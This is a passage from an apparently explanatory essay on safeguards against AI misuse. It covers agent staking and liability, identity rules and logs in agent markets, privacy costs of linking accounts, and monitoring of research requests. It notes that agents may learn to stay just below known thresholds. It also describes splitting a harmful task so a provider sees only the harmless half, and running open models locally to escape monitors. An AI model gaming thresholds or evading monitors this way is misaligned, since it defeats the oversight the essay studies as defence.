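- Agents deposit money before high-stakes work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently.
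- Liability rules and compulsory insurance give owners a financial reason to use safer agents.

The identity rule would provide much of what Sun and colleagues show is missing. If the recruiter's agent had to buy both totals under one identity, a monitor reading the market's log could connect the purchases. The monitor would still have to detect that the two totals together reveal a salary, and a recruiter with two legal companies might buy one total through each. Even if nobody recognised the leak in time, the log would help assign blame.

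Tomašev and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment, and they acknowledge the design's problems. Safety checks cost money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers pay more for certified safety. Agents may learn to stay just below any known threshold, so the paper recommends keeping some thresholds secret. Whoever controls the identity register and the logs would have great power over the market, and a company or the network of agents itself might take control of them. The rules also bind only agents that join the market. To attract most agents, the market would need many connections to the outside world, and harm could spread through any of them.

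### The case against linking everything

All of these defences work better when providers know more about their users. But the signals that connect accounts, such as payment details, timing and network routes, also identify innocent people who want privacy for good reasons. Removing names from grouped conversations helps, but *CLIOPATRA* shows that private information can still leak from the descriptions of the groups.

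Anthropic's investigations give an idea of how much a provider can learn. While tracing requests that Chinese companies had secretly forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found names and email addresses, a technology company's internal plans and working passwords for a Russian government database. Some customers avoid this exposure through zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. The covert research platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content, but banning such services would take the same protection from honest customers. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible compromise. In principle, these could let people prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are.

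Researchers are especially at risk of being wrongly suspected because their work resembles what monitors look for. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A virologist studying how a disease spreads may ask many of the same questions as someone who wants to spread it. Linking activity across more accounts, models and companies would let monitors see more of those questions together. This could clear an honest researcher whose project makes sense as a whole, or it could make innocent questions look like a harmful plan.

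Providers also can't link requests to models that people run on their own computers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an attacker could run the weak model privately, so a provider would receive only the harmless half of the task. Once an open model can do every part of the task, providers will have no requests to link.
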